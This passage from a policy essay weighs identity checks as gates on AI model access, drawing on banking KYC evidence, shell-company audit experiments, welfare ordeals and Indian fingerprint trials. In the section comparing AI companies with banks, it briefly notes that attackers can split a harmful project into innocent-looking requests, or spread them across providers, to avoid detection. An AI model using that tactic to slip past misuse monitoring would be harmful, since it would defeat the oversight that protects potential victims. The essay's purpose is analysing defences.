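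Displacement also varies between attackers and grows with time. In *Who Does Withholding Delay?*, Commey (2026) models attackers and defenders who each look for a substitute when a company withholds a model. They might steal one, buy access through an intermediary, or wait for a competitor's release. Commey's illustrative rate for sophisticated attackers implies an average wait of about a year, with half finding a substitute within about nine months and 90 percent within about two years and five months. At that rate, the general gate in the example would go from 1,667 exclusions per prevented harm to about 8,300 in less than two years, even if the check stayed the same. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026) reports that some malicious users already use different models at different stages of their work.

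Honest users look for substitutes too. Commey shows that if attackers find them faster, restricting the model gives attackers more time with the capability than defenders get. Restriction may still be justified, because it may keep out opportunists who would never find a substitute. In Commey's comparison with several ways of releasing the model's weights, controlled access did best where misuse was severe and attackers were slow to find substitutes. It was the best option in 18 percent of 2,048 combinations of assumptions, but that share varied from 8 to 32 percent when Commey narrowed or widened the ranges of those assumptions.

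### How strict should a check be?

An identity check's benefits can exceed its costs even when the check is too strict. It makes sense to keep tightening the check only until the next step would cost as much as it saves. In *The optimal amount of fraud is non-zero*, McKenzie similarly argues that the best level of payment fraud for a business is greater than zero. A shop could eliminate card fraud by refusing cards, but it would lose far more in sales than it saved.

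The next table applies this rule to the sensitive capability. There are 10,000 applicants, 50 of them malicious, and half of the blocked harm happens anyway. The numbers are again assumptions. The first two steps together are the earlier check, which stopped 30 attackers and lost about 500 legitimate users.

| Step added | Extra attackers stopped | Extra harms prevented | Extra legitimate users lost | Exclusions per extra harm |
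|---|---|---|---|---|
| Payment card | 10 | 5 | 50 | 10 |
| Document and selfie | 20 | 10 | 450 | 45 |
| Confirmation from an employer | 5 | 2.5 | 1,000 | 400 |
| Interview in person | 2 | 1 | 2,000 | 2,000 |

Suppose that preventing one harm is worth 1,000 exclusions. The first three steps are then worth adding and the interview is not. But a company that looked only at the totals for all four steps would see 3,500 exclusions for 18.5 prevented harms, or about 189 per harm, and the full gate would seem well worth adopting. The early steps exclude so few people per prevented harm that the average hides the interview's ratio, which is above 1,000.

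The table probably overstates the benefit of the later steps, because it assumes that attackers blocked at any step are equally likely to go elsewhere. Someone who passes the card and passport checks but fails the employer check has shown some persistence, and persistent people are more likely to look for another route. The order of the steps also matters, because if the company asked for the employer's confirmation first, it would lose freelancers before learning whether a simple card check would have caught the same attackers.

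The value of preventing a harm depends on the capability, so the right point to stop adding checks does too. That point might come before the document check for drafting emails and after the interview for work on dangerous pathogens.

### When does friction deter the right people?

Friction can also help separate the people a benefit is meant for from everyone else. In *Targeting Transfers through Restrictions on Recipients*, the economists Nichols and Zeckhauser (1982) considered how a government could give aid to people who need it when it cannot fully tell them apart from impostors. They used "ordeal" to mean a pure burden that people must bear to qualify, such as a tedious procedure. Suppose one person would gain 100 units of wellbeing from a benefit and another would gain 10. An ordeal that reduces wellbeing by 11 units deters the second person, while the first still gains 89.

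An ordeal can also work by burdening impostors more. Nichols and Zeckhauser give the example of requiring welfare recipients to do menial work for low pay. People with few alternatives give up relatively little by doing it, but someone with a concealed job would have to give up hours at that job. They conclude that such restrictions must burden impostors substantially more than they burden the intended recipients.

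Alatas, Banerjee and colleagues tested a mild ordeal with the Indonesian government in 400 villages (*Self-Targeting*, 2013). The programme paid poor families about $130 a year for six years. In some villages, officials visited households and automatically enrolled those who passed a test based on about 30 easily seen assets, such as a motorbike. In the others, people had to travel a few kilometres and queue to take the same test, losing about half a day's work.

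Requiring an application improved targeting. Beneficiaries in villages that required one consumed 21 percent less per person than beneficiaries in villages with automatic screening, and the very poorest households were twice as likely to receive money. But only about 60 percent of the very poorest applied, so even this small burden kept out many of the people the programme was for.

The researchers also tried making registration harder, by moving the site further away or requiring both spouses to attend. Neither change improved the selection of applicants. The longer distance reduced applications, but by roughly the same proportion among rich and poor. According to the researchers' model, richer people stayed away mainly because they expected to fail the asset test, so even a small burden made applying not worthwhile.

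This result is discouraging for a simple passport check, because an attacker with a clean passport expects to pass and so has no reason to stay away. A small burden might deter more attackers if it came before a test they expect to fail, such as proving that they have permission to attack a client's systems.

Onboarding friction can also deter the wrong people, because a criminal planning a profitable fraud may value an account far more than a translator who wants help with one contract. If the criminal would gain 100 units from access and the translator 10, an ordeal that imposes a burden of 11 units on each deters only the translator.

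An attacker can also spread the cost of one verification over many uses. If finding documents, taking a selfie and waiting costs anyone the equivalent of $30, that is less than a third of a cent per request for someone who sends 10,000 malicious requests, but $10 per question for someone who asks three. *Proof-of-Agentness* (2026), a proposal for testing whether a website visitor is an AI agent, faces the same problem because one verification can cover many operations. Repeating the test would counter this, but it would also burden ordinary users more.

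An identity check can be a reasonable deterrent to bulk abuse, but it is a poor one against a single determined attacker. At $30 each, verifying the roughly 24,000 accounts that Anthropic linked to unauthorised distillation of Claude would have cost about $720,000, while an honest developer with one account would have paid $30. A well-funded laboratory could afford that, but if each person could verify only one account, it would also need documents from about 24,000 people.

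### Rare catastrophes could outweigh everything else

Some harms are so large that even a tiny chance of preventing one could justify much inconvenience. In *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*, the median expert put the annual risk of a human-caused epidemic that kills 100,000 people at 0.3 percent. The estimate rose to 1.5 percent if language models gained certain abilities, such as matching a top team of virologists on a troubleshooting test.

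If AI access causes all of that rise, it adds about 1,200 expected deaths a year. Assuming that preventing one death is worth $10 million, an identity check that removed 1 percent of the added risk would be worth $120 million a year. It could exclude 50,000 legitimate users a year and still be worthwhile if each of them lost less than $2,400.

But nobody has measured the 1 percent. If the true figure were 0.01 percent, each of the 50,000 could lose only $24 before the gate did more harm than good. So H dominates the calculation, and the answer depends on a guess about what the gate contributes. In *Forecasting Biosecurity Risks from LLMs*, the experts lowered their forecasts almost to the baseline when they considered safeguards. Those safeguards included mandatory screening of synthetic DNA orders as well as protections on the models, so the drop does not measure what an identity check alone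 would achieve.

The size of the risk is also uncertain. The Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* reports that most forecasters slightly lowered their predictions after seeing a randomised trial of whether language models helped people with laboratory work. Anterola and colleagues found the evidence on biology too limited to support a numerical threshold.

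Catastrophic risk justifies a narrow gate much more easily than a broad one. If a gate on sensitive biology excluded 500 people instead of 50,000, and each lost no more than $2,400, it would be worthwhile even if it removed only 0.01 percent of the added risk. A company can therefore defend the narrow gate even if it is unsure of H by a factor of 100. To defend passport checks for every user, including those who only want help with a cover letter, it would have to show that people can get the dangerous help through ordinary use and that checking everyone would stop those seeking it.

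### Adding up losses can hide unfairness

The formula treats 50,000 people losing $50 each as equivalent to 2,500 people losing $1,000 each. Many would object, especially if the same people fail every check because they cannot get a passport. Eyal and Herlitz, who introduced a set of essays on the ethics of ordeals, give long waits, travel and form-filling in healthcare as examples. Someone with a claim to treatment may reasonably complain about such obstacles even if they make the system more efficient overall.

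Access to an AI model is usually less urgent than medical care, but losing it can affect a person's work or security. *Asymmetry by Design* warns that heavily restricted access can shut out independent researchers, small security start-ups and poorly funded defenders, even when they have the necessary skills. Rich organisations would then get AI-assisted defences while others remained exposed.

One reply is to give more weight to losses for people who are already badly off. That helps, but somebody has to choose the weights, and a large enough benefit to others can still outweigh those losses. A firmer approach is to set a minimum standard first. A company could reject any gate that some group of legitimate users has no realistic way to pass, then compare the benefits and drawbacks of the gates that remain. For example, an applicant without a passport might get a human review or a less sensitive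 version of the service.

Fairness to victims matters as well. A pensioner who loses her savings to AI-assisted fraud never applied for an account and had no say in how easily the fraudster got one. The objection that identity checks exclude some people is therefore a better argument for offering other ways to pass them than for having no checks.

### A verified name can help after the check

An identity check may be useful even when a malicious person passes it. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) argues that linking access to verified identities and auditable records deters misuse. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) recommends logging and identity requirements for the most capable systems, so that every use can be traced to an accountable party.

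The formula already counts people whom the check deters from applying, because they are part of c. To include people who pass, let g be the share of their harm that a verified name prevents, either by making them hesitate or by helping investigators stop them sooner. The left side becomes

p · [c · (1 − d) + (1 − c) · g] · H

In the first example, 40 malicious people get through the general gate. If g is 10 percent, verified names prevent another 4 harms, and the number of exclusions per harm prevented falls from 1,667 to about 1,470. If g is 50 percent, they prevent another 20, and the number falls to 1,000. Verified names therefore help, but moving the gate to one sensitive capability made far more difference.

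The value of g should be highest for people who used their own documents and live where the police will act. It would be low for a foreign intelligence officer and could be negative for someone using a stolen identity, since investigators might waste time on the victim. Companies already hold payment details and login addresses for many accounts, so g should include only what a passport adds to those records.

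## Have identity checks in banking reduced crime?

Know-your-customer (KYC) checks have been tried longest in banking, and the evidence that they have reduced crime is weak. Authorities seize well under 1 percent of the money that criminals launder, and when researchers posed as suspicious customers, many firms never asked them for identification. But seizures are a poor measure of crimes prevented, and AI companies can see some things about their customers that banks cannot.

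### How banks came to check their customers

The US Congress passed the Bank Secrecy Act in 1970, after growing reports of people carrying bags of cash of doubtful origin into banks, according to the IRS's *Bank Secrecy Act History and Law* (2006). The act required banks to report cash transactions over $10,000, identify the people making them, and keep records that investigators could follow. According to *History of Anti-Money Laundering Laws* by FinCEN, the US Treasury's financial crime agency, Congress later made money laundering (passing off criminal money as legitimate) a crime in itself and banned customers from splitting up cash deposits to avoid the reports. It then required banks to report suspicious activity too.

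In 1989, the G7 countries set up the Financial Action Task Force (FATF). *Estimating illicit financial flows resulting from drug trafficking* (Pietschmann and Walker, 2011), a report for the UN Office on Drugs and Crime, describes how its standards spread. The task force published 40 recommendations in 1990, which extended the rules from drug money to the proceeds of all serious crimes. In 2000, it began listing countries with weak rules, and the threat of being listed alone led many to change their laws. More than 180 countries have committed to the standards.

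After the September 2001 attacks, Congress strengthened customer identification, required all financial institutions to run anti-money-laundering programmes, and let them share information with one another. Judge and Kashyap (2024) describe the history of the US rules as largely a "one-way ratchet", in which their aims and reach keep growing.

A US bank must identify its customers, look harder at the riskier ones, and report cash transactions that total more than $10,000 in a day and any activity that might be criminal. It must not tell the customer about a suspicious activity report. Financial institutions file roughly 4 million of these reports a year, according to PolicyRisk's *Bank Secrecy Act & Anti-Money Laundering*. Neglecting these duties can be very expensive. *TD Bank's $3 Billion Hit* (Kutler, 2024) discusses the US penalty against the Canadian-owned bank.

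### How much criminal money do authorities seize?

Pietschmann and Walker estimated that authorities seize about 0.2 percent of the money that criminals launder. They divided $3.1 billion in seizures by $1.6 trillion in laundered money, and both numbers are uncertain.

The $3.1 billion total came from US State Department data for 2010 or the latest year available. The data covered 62 countries, but only 38 of them contributed to the total. North America accounted for more than 80 percent of it, so countries elsewhere either seized very little or kept poor records.

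The $1.6 trillion is a rough estimate because criminals try to hide the money. Pietschmann and Walker pooled earlier studies, which used different methods and covered different crimes, and concluded that money equal to about 2.7 percent of world output was available for laundering in 2009. Their range of 2.1 to 4 percent would put the seizure rate between about 0.13 and 0.25 percent. Including tax and customs offences would raise the laundering total and lower the rate further. Pietschmann and Walker advise readers to treat such totals with caution.

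But the broad conclusion can hold even if the errors are quite large. Authorities would have had to seize five times the recorded amount to reach even 1 percent. They did far better with drugs, seizing more than 20 percent of the world's illicit opiates and more than 40 percent of its cocaine. Pietschmann and Walker blamed countries for failing to apply existing rules, rather than a lack of rules.

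Ronald Pol was more pessimistic about the whole system in *Anti-money laundering* (2020). Pol estimated that the rules help authorities intercept about $3 billion of the $3 trillion that criminals make each year, or 0.1 percent (quoted in Marginal Revolution's *The Anti-Money Laundering Fraud*, 2021). The UN report has almost the same intercepted sum, so Pol's rate is lower mainly because Pol used a larger estimate of criminal income. Pol warns that the data are "poorly validated" and that the findings cannot be definitive.

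### What do the rules cost?

Pol put the cost of compliance for banks and other businesses at more than $300 billion a year, or over $100 for each dollar recovered. That total may be much too high. The Heritage Foundation, a think tank critical of the US rules, put their cost at between $4.8 billion and $8 billion a year. The United States produces about a quarter of the world's output, so if costs elsewhere were in proportion, the world total would be about $19 billion to $32 billion, roughly a tenth of Pol's figure or less. The proportion is only a guess, but the foundation was arguing that the rules cost too much, so it had no obvious reason to understate their cost.

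These estimates cover the whole anti-money-laundering system, including the staff who monitor transactions and write reports, so identity checks are only part of what they measure. But Pol's figure counts what businesses spend, so it leaves out the losses of honest customers whom banks refuse. It also leaves out the loss of civil liberties, which Judge and Kashyap say people often fail to notice.

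Comparing the rules' costs with the money recovered also leaves out any crime they prevent, and prevention is their main purpose. A police force that spent $100 million a year and recovered $1 million in stolen goods might still be worth having if it deterred burglars.

### Asking 3,773 firms for an untraceable company

Criminals who hide behind a company often use a shell company, which has no real business. Shell companies are legal, and many have honest uses, such as holding other assets. Setting one up takes hours or days and costs a few hundred to a few thousand dollars. International rules require that authorities be able to find the person who really controls a shell company. To do this, governments usually rely on the firms that create and sell the companies, known as corporate service providers, so these providers are supposed to ask for identity documents.

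In *Global Shell Games*, Findley, Nielson and Sharman tested whether providers of shell companies check their customers' identities. In 2010 and 2011, they sent 7,466 emails to 3,773 providers in 182 countries. The emails came from 21 fictitious consultants who wanted a company to limit their liability, pay less tax and keep their business confidential. The standard emails asked what the company would cost and which documents the provider needed. The consultants said they travelled a lot and preferred email. The researchers added spelling and grammar mistakes for consultants from countries where English is not the main language.

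The researchers randomly assigned different versions of the email to the providers:

- **Low risk.** The consultant came from a rich country with little perceived corruption, such as Sweden or New Zealand.
- **Corruption risk.** The consultant came from a country with a reputation for corruption, such as Uzbekistan or Equatorial Guinea, and worked in government procurement, where bribery is common.
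- **Terrorist-financing risk.** The consultant was a citizen of Lebanon, Pakistan, Palestine or Yemen, lived in Saudi Arabia and worked for Muslim charities.
- **Extra payment.** The consultant offered to pay more for confidentiality.

Other versions of the email mentioned the FATF rules or the penalties for breaking them. Because the versions were assigned at random, the providers receiving each one were similar on average, so differences in their answers could be attributed to differences between the emails.

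A provider followed the rules if it asked for a certified copy of a government photo ID. It followed them partly if it asked for weaker identification, and broke them if it offered a company without asking for any identification. Two people classified each answer separately, and a senior researcher settled disagreements.

Of all the providers that replied, 48 percent did not ask for proper identification, and 22 percent asked for none at all. One provider told a consultant with the terrorist-financing profile that it could form the company anonymously "for an extra $25".

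The table gives results from the international sample, which included only 63 US firms. The researchers tested most US providers separately.

| Email version | Emails sent | No reply | Refused | Asked for no ID | Asked for weaker ID | Asked for certified ID |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low risk | 1,118 | 45% | 11% | 9% | 16% | 19% |
| Corruption risk | 429 | 54% | 8% | 9% | 14% | 15% |
| Terrorist-financing risk | 425 | 58% | 10% | 5% | 11% | 15% |
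| Extra payment | 381 | 50% | 12% | 6% | 18% | 14% |

Providers are supposed to check riskier customers more carefully, but they asked fewer of them for certified ID, mostly because fewer providers replied to them. Among the providers that replied, 34 percent asked the low-risk consultants for certified ID, compared with 33 percent for the consultants who posed a corruption risk and 37 percent for those who posed a terrorist-financing risk. So the providers avoided some risky customers by not replying, but barely changed how they checked the rest.

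If providers were ignoring emails to screen people out, the rules would work better than the replies suggest. The researchers emailed providers that had not replied, asking only whether they were still in business. About nine in ten of those that had ignored every earlier email ignored this one too. Most of the silence therefore had nothing to do with risk. But the terrorist-financing email went unanswered 13 percentage points more often than the low-risk one, so some providers were being careful.

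### Why were tax havens stricter than rich countries?

Findley and colleagues also calculated that a customer would have to approach, on average, about 25 providers in tax havens, 12 in developing countries and 8 in rich countries before one offered to set up a company without asking for ID. Providers in Jersey, the Cayman Islands and the Bahamas never made such an offer. In the US sample, 77 percent of emails got no reply, but about four in ten of the providers that replied didn't ask for any ID.

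Lack of money doesn't explain this, since poorer countries did better than rich ones. Lack of information doesn't seem to either. Telling providers outside the United States about the FATF rule barely changed the share that offered a company without ID. But in the United States, mentioning that the tax authority enforced disclosure cut such offers from 11 to 8 percent of emails. *Anonymous shell companies* (Allred, Findley and colleagues, 2017) found that providers in tax havens did respond to mentions of international law.

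Enforcement probably matters more than the wording of the rules. Providers almost always asked for identification in several countries that regulated them, while the United States did not license them at all.

A broader comparison supports this only weakly. *Does Changing the Rules Change Behaviour?* (Findley, Gullo and colleagues, 2022) compared the experiment with a database of financial laws in 61 countries and territories. The strictness of the laws in 2010 accounted for about 17 percent of the variation in how well providers complied. Laws had become much stricter by 2010, and by 2015 even the worst-scoring places had stricter laws than most of the best-scoring places had in 1990.

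The researchers repeated the experiment in 2020 and 2021, with about 5,400 emails. Ten percent of emails led to an offer without ID, up from 8.7 percent, and the share leading to a request for certified ID fell from 9.7 to 5.6 percent. The list of providers had changed, so these results don't prove that compliance got worse, but they show no sign that a decade of new rules had improved it.

### Did banks do better?

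Providers of shell companies are often small and lightly regulated, so banks may behave differently. Findley, Nielson and Sharman (2024) therefore tested banks too in *Banking bad?*. They set up a dozen real companies around the world and sent more than 15,000 emails to about 5,000 banks, asking to open accounts. Some companies came from places associated with corruption, terrorism or tax evasion, and the revenues stated in the emails ranged from $500,000 to $30 million.

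The banks treated high- and low-risk companies only slightly differently. They did not respond to the size of the revenue, which makes it less likely that they were knowingly taking risks for money. Findley and colleagues suggest that staff were following routines. If an employee has to send every applicant the same list of documents, the applicant's country may have little effect on the reply.

There are two reasons to be cautious about this result. First, *Behavioral Institutionalism* (Findley, Nielson and Sharman, 2021), an earlier draft of the study, reports that only 22.7 percent of the emails got a reply. Second, a bank can treat all customers alike and still be strict. One that demanded a passport from every customer would be insensitive to risk but would still know who they were. The result is therefore weaker evidence against identity checks than against the later steps of KYC, in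 which the bank is supposed to judge what each customer might do.

The president of the FATF made a similar complaint in 2021, saying that most banks and companies "take a basic tick-box approach", filling in forms correctly without looking at the real risks. An AI company that tells its reviewers to check whether each applicant has filled in the "purpose" box could easily have the same problem.

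### Could the checks still prevent crime?

The best argument for KYC is that the seizure rate doesn't measure deterrence. Suppose the checks deterred half of all money launderers. Criminals would launder half as much, the authorities would probably seize half as much, and the seizure rate would still be 0.2 percent. A low rate is therefore consistent with a large reduction in crime. In the earlier *Uncomfortable truths?*, Pol calls the seizure rate only an "interim proxy" for effectiveness.

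It would be better to measure crime directly, but it is hard to know how much there would have been without the checks. Almost every country adopted similar rules, which leaves few places to compare. Pol also complains that the system has never had specific, measurable targets for reducing crime.

We can roughly calculate how much crime the rules would need to prevent to be worthwhile. Pietschmann and Walker cite research suggesting that drug abuse costs society about twice what drug traffickers earn. If the same ratio held for other crimes, preventing $150 billion of criminal income a year would justify the rules' costs, which Pol puts at $300 billion. That is 5 percent of Pol's estimate of all criminal income. If the rules cost a tenth as much, they would need to prevent only 0.5 percent. Neither figure is absurd, but we can't tell from the seizure data whether the checks prevent that much.

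The other argument is that records help investigators. Pietschmann and Walker describe this as the main reason for anti-money-laundering measures, which let the authorities trace money to the crime behind it and break up the group responsible. A provider in St Kitts that asked for certified passport copies could have given them to police looking for the owner.

The harm from missing records is easier to illustrate. In December 2009, officials in Bangkok found North Korean weapons bound for Iran on a plane leased by a New Zealand shell company. Investigators could not trace the shipment further because there was no information about who controlled the company. But examples like this don't show how often investigators solve a case using a recorded name, or how often the name belongs to a stand-in. A suspicious activity report is also useful only if an investigator finds it among millions.

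The banking evidence shows that governments can spend decades tightening identity rules without learning whether they work, though it doesn't show that KYC is useless. An AI company could avoid this uncertainty by deciding in advance what its checks should reduce, such as the number of banned users who return, and measuring that before and after it introduces the checks.

### Where AI companies have an advantage over banks

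AI companies can often see what a customer is trying to do. A bank might see a car dealer send $9,000 to a builder, which could be a bribe or payment for a new roof. By contrast, an AI company might see someone ask for code to break into a hospital's patient records.

There are also far fewer frontier AI companies to supervise. In the first shell company experiment, about one in 12 emails to the international sample led to an offer to form a company without ID. If each provider's answer were independent, a criminal who wrote to 30 providers would have about a 93 percent chance of getting at least one offer. Only a handful of companies make frontier models, so a user rejected by one has fewer others to try. This advantage is smaller if resellers or open-weight models offer something nearly as good.

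AI companies can also limit the check to a few sensitive capabilities. A bank has to identify pensioners and students as well as importers, and people checking that many applicants tend to fall back on routine. A company reviewing a few hundred organisations that want to test power grids can spend hours on each. Experienced reviewers could notice when an applicant's story makes no sense, as long as the company doesn't have them only check that the paperwork is complete.

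Finally, AI companies may have less to gain from bad customers. A launderer might bring a bank millions of dollars in deposits, while a small-time fraudster might pay an AI company $20 a month and badly damage its reputation. This advantage is weaker than it looks because the banks in the experiment did not respond to larger revenues. It also doesn't apply to a laboratory that buys millions of exchanges with a model to distil it.

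### Where banks have an advantage over AI companies

A bank can often act after a customer has done something suspicious, because the money may still be in the account, where the bank can freeze it and the authorities can seize it. If the customer has already sent the money to another bank, that bank should have a record of who received it. An AI company can close a user's account, but that does not recover working attack code the user has already copied, and no second institution records who receives the code next.

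AI-assisted crimes are also harder to trace to an account than bank fraud is. Investigators can trace a stolen payment to the account that received it. They usually can't tell from a piece of malware whether an AI model helped write it, let alone which company's model or whose account was used. An AI company can search its records for matching code, but investigators must first have a reason to ask. A verified name may therefore be less useful for solving an AI-assisted crime than for solving a bank fraud.

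Suspicious activity that has been split up is also harder to detect in AI use than in banking. If a customer makes three cash deposits of $4,000 in a day, the bank's software can add them up and check whether the total exceeds $10,000. An attacker can likewise divide a harmful project into requests that look innocent, but the AI company can't simply add up a question about network protocols and a request to debug a script. Detection is even harder if the attacker spreads the requests across several companies.

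Stand-ins are probably also easier to find for AI accounts than for bank accounts. A launderer who uses someone else's bank account has to trust that person not to take the money, while someone who borrows a verified AI account risks little more than the subscription fee.

Banks also face legal duties that AI companies mostly don't. They must report suspicious customers to the government, and supervisors inspect their checks. AI companies generally write their own rules for checking ordinary customers and decide which cases to report. The shell company experiment suggests that licensing and inspection could matter a great deal, because providers did best in places that licensed and inspected them. A regulator could test AI companies similarly by sending them pairs of applications that differ only in how risky they look.

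The experiments are most relevant to checks on businesses. OpenAI and Anthropic both compare a company's details with official records, but a record may contain only what the company chose to enter. When Findley, Gullo and colleagues wrote their paper, the UK's register of company owners did not require proof of identity, and its entries included a "Mr XXXXXX" and a Jesus Christ living in Heaven. A valid registration number may show only that someone filled in a form and paid a fee. Anthropic asks small security-testing firms for evidence of real work, which would take much more effort to fake.

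## Which legitimate users do identity checks shut out?

Identity checks tend to shut out people who are already disadvantaged, such as those without current identity documents or institutional backing. In banking and welfare, researchers have measured large losses among people who were not suspected of wrongdoing. There is much less evidence on AI. AI companies' rules show which groups cannot pass the checks, but not how many people are in those groups.

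### People without the right papers

According to the World Bank's *Global progress in identification*, more than 800 million people have no official proof of identity, down from 850 million in 2021. Over half are children whose births nobody registered, so fewer than 400 million are adults. Nearly every adult in most regions has some form of ID, but about one in five in sub-Saharan Africa has none, and in nine countries there the share is more than three in ten. Women are often less likely than men to have ID. In Niger, the gap is 20 percentage points.

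About 41 percent of adults without ID say they cannot buy a SIM card, so many of them have trouble getting online in the first place. Counting everyone without ID would therefore overstate how many people AI companies exclude.

Some people have ID, but not the kind that a company accepts. *Who Lacks ID in America Today?* (Rothschild, Novey and Hanmer, 2024), a survey of US citizens of voting age, estimated that about 2.6 million had no government photo ID and nearly 21 million had no current driving licence. Many of the 21 million could show a passport instead. But a person whose only photo ID is an expired licence would fail the checks at OpenAI and Anthropic, which both require an unexpired document, even though many surveys count that person as having ID.

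Banking surveys show how often missing papers keep people out of a service they might want. The latest edition of the largest one, the World Bank's Global Findex, surveyed about 145,000 adults in 141 economies and found that 1.3 billion adults have no account, according to FinDev Gateway's *Global Findex Database*. Interviewers read out possible reasons for not having an account, and people can agree with as many as they like. Lack of money is the main barrier for most adults without accounts, according to the World Bank's *Global Findex 2025 figure list* (2025), though in India the most common reason is that a relative already has one.

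In the 2017 round, about a fifth of adults without accounts said they lacked the necessary documents. The question gave an identity card and a wage slip as examples, so a market trader with a valid passport but no wage slip could have agreed. Many who agreed also had too little money to use an account, and would not have opened one even if the bank had waived the paperwork.

The FDIC (2024), which regulates and insures US banks, surveyed almost 30,000 households in 2023 and estimated that 4.2 percent of US households, or about 5.6 million, had no bank account. Of these, 13 percent (about 730,000) chose "Don't have personal identification required to open an account" as a reason, but only 5.1 percent (about 290,000) called it the main reason. The most common main reason was not having enough money for the minimum balance.

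The share of households that named missing ID as a reason for not having an account was 20.4 percent among those that had never had one and 4.8 percent among those that had. That makes sense, because anyone who had opened an account must have passed the check. The share was also higher among households that wanted an account. Combining the FDIC's figures gives about 270,000 households, or about 0.2 percent of all US households, that both wanted an account and named missing ID as a reason for not having one.

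Having no bank account can keep people out of AI programmes. Anthropic's Defense Access and OpenAI's Daybreak Blue both require a paid plan. The FDIC found that two-thirds of households without a bank account also had no prepaid card or online payment service such as PayPal. These cash-only households would struggle to pay for a subscription. They number about 3.7 million, five times the number that cited missing ID, and most are poor. The Federal Reserve's *Economic Well-Being of U.S. Households in 2025* (2026) reports that 21 percent of adults with family incomes below $25,000 had no bank account, compared with 1 percent of those with incomes of $100,000 or more.

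### Honest customers who cost too much to check

A company can also exclude people without looking at their identity documents. Suppose a small charity sends money to a country at war. Its bank earns $300 a year from the account and spends $1,000 a year checking where the money goes. The bank loses $700 a year even if the charity is honest, so it closes the account. It may drop every charity that works in war zones for the same reason, a practice called de-risking.

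The best data on de-risking concern banks that act for other banks. When a customer of a small Bosnian bank sells to a German buyer, the bank usually has no account with the buyer's bank, so it relies on a larger "correspondent" bank to pass the payment across the border. *On the global retreat of correspondent banks* (Rice and von Peter, 2020) used payment messages from the SWIFT network and found that the number of active correspondents fell by 20 percent between 2011 and 2018, even as the value of payments rose. Rice and von Peter wrote the paper for the Bank for International Settlements (BIS), which is owned by central banks.

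Almost every country lost correspondent banks. The declines ranged from 12 percent in northern America to about 30 percent in Latin America and Oceania. The number of country pairs exchanging payments also fell, from 10,800 to 9,800. *Next generation correspondent banking* (Garratt, Koo Wilkens and Shin, 2024) found that the decline in correspondents had continued to 2022.

Identity checks only partly explain why banks ended these relationships. In a survey that Rice and von Peter cite, about 40 percent of banks said they had ended relationships because their business strategy changed. About a third said that relationships were no longer profitable, because of the cost of checking customers or for other economic reasons, and 22 percent mentioned compliance and reputation.

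Countries that the Financial Action Task Force had repeatedly listed as high-risk lost about 20 percentage points more of their correspondent banks than other countries did, after allowing for differences such as economic growth. A country's weak rules are little evidence against any particular exporter or family there, even if the checks are arguably meant to have this effect. The BIS later found that most of the places that newly joined the 50 worst-hit in 2019 were small island states and dependent territories, where a bank has few customers to spread the cost of its checks across.

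Complete loss of access was rare, since most countries could still send payments through longer chains of banks. But longer chains cost more, partly because each bank repeats the checks. Smets (2025), in *Cross-border payments*, puts the average cost of sending $200 abroad in early 2025 at 6.5 percent, or $13. The checks account for only part of that, because it also includes currency conversion and other charges.

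### What happened to exporters whose banks lost access

*Broken Relationships* (Borchert, De Haas and colleagues, 2023) measures how the retreat of correspondent banks affected firms in Bosnia and Herzegovina, Croatia, Hungary and Turkey. Many of these banks left after June 2014, when US authorities fined the French bank BNP Paribas $8.9 billion for breaking sanctions. The fine had nothing to do with the firms' own conduct, so researchers can use it to see what happens when a firm loses services through no fault of its own.

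The researchers surveyed banks about which correspondent banks they had lost, mapped the surveyed banks' branches, and matched the branches to nearby exporters. They then compared exporters in places where a branch had lost a correspondent with similar exporters in places where no branch had yet lost one.

Exporters in the affected places were 3.8 percentage points less likely to export in the year of the loss, and 35.2 points less likely after four years. Two years after the loss, their exports were 53.2 percent lower than comparison firms' exports. They offset part of this drop by selling more at home. After four years, they employed 11.8 percent fewer people.

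Borchert and colleagues conclude from these large and lasting losses that firms typically could not just switch to another bank. The study assumes that the two groups would otherwise have followed the same path. One of its two statistical methods found no sign of earlier differences, while the other found small ones. But among only the firms whose own main bank had lost a correspondent, the initial fall in the chance of exporting was slightly larger, at 5.1 points, as one would expect if the lost correspondents were to blame. *Broken Relationships*, a later version of the study by Kirschenmann, Borchert and colleagues, reports that small and medium-sized firms had especially large losses and that some firms closed.

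An AI company faces a similar temptation to de-risk. Suppose a rejected customer pays $20 a month, and a proper human review takes two hours of a specialist's time at $60 an hour. The review would cost $120, half of what the customer pays in a year. The company can save that money by letting the rejection stand, but the customer bears the loss. The formula for when a gate is worthwhile counts that loss in full, whereas a company that looks only at its own accounts would count little more than the lost subscription.

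### Fingerprints at the ration shop

India's ration shops sell subsidised food to poor households. Shopkeepers sometimes record sales that never took place and sell the grain elsewhere. To stop this, the state of Jharkhand began requiring a fingerprint from a household member at each purchase and checking it against Aadhaar, India's national identity system.

*Identity Verification Standards in Welfare Programs* (Muralidharan, Niehaus and Sukhtankar, 2025) reports a randomised trial of a fingerprint requirement for collecting government food. The state introduced the requirement early in some of the 132 sub-districts, chosen at random, and later in the rest. The researchers compared how much food the government sent to the shops with how much households said they had received. The difference is "leakage", most of which is theft.

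The fingerprint requirement did not reduce leakage on its own. A fingerprint shows that someone from the household came to the shop, but not how much rice they received. A dishonest shopkeeper could check the print correctly and still hand over 20 kilograms while recording 25.

The requirement hurt some eligible households. About a quarter of eligible households had not linked any member's Aadhaar number to their ration card when the trial began, and the value of the food these households received fell by about 10 percent. For the average household, the main burden was slightly more time and trouble.

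Leakage fell in the next stage. From mid-2017, the government used the electronic sales records to work out how much grain each shop should have left over, and sent it that much less. Shopkeepers who had stolen the leftover grain now ran short. They passed some of the shortage on to their customers, so about a fifth to a third of the cut in deliveries came out of food that households would otherwise have received. Muralidharan and colleagues estimate that 1.5 million to 2 million legitimate beneficiaries lost their benefits at some point during the reforms.

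In Ideas for India's *Balancing corruption and exclusion*, the economist Jean Drèze and others argue that the researchers' summaries of their results gave the impression of experimental evidence that fingerprint checks had reduced leakage, when there was none. They are right about the randomised part of the study. Leakage fell when the government changed how it allocated grain, but that change was not randomised, so the causes of the fall are less certain. The evidence that the checks hurt unregistered households is stronger than the evidence that they stopped theft.

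The Jharkhand reform, like a passport check on an AI account, established who somebody was, but the harm in both cases depends on what happens afterwards. The government made progress against theft only when it started using the records of what each shop had sold. Similarly, an AI company that verified every user but never examined suspicious requests could exclude honest people without stopping much abuse.

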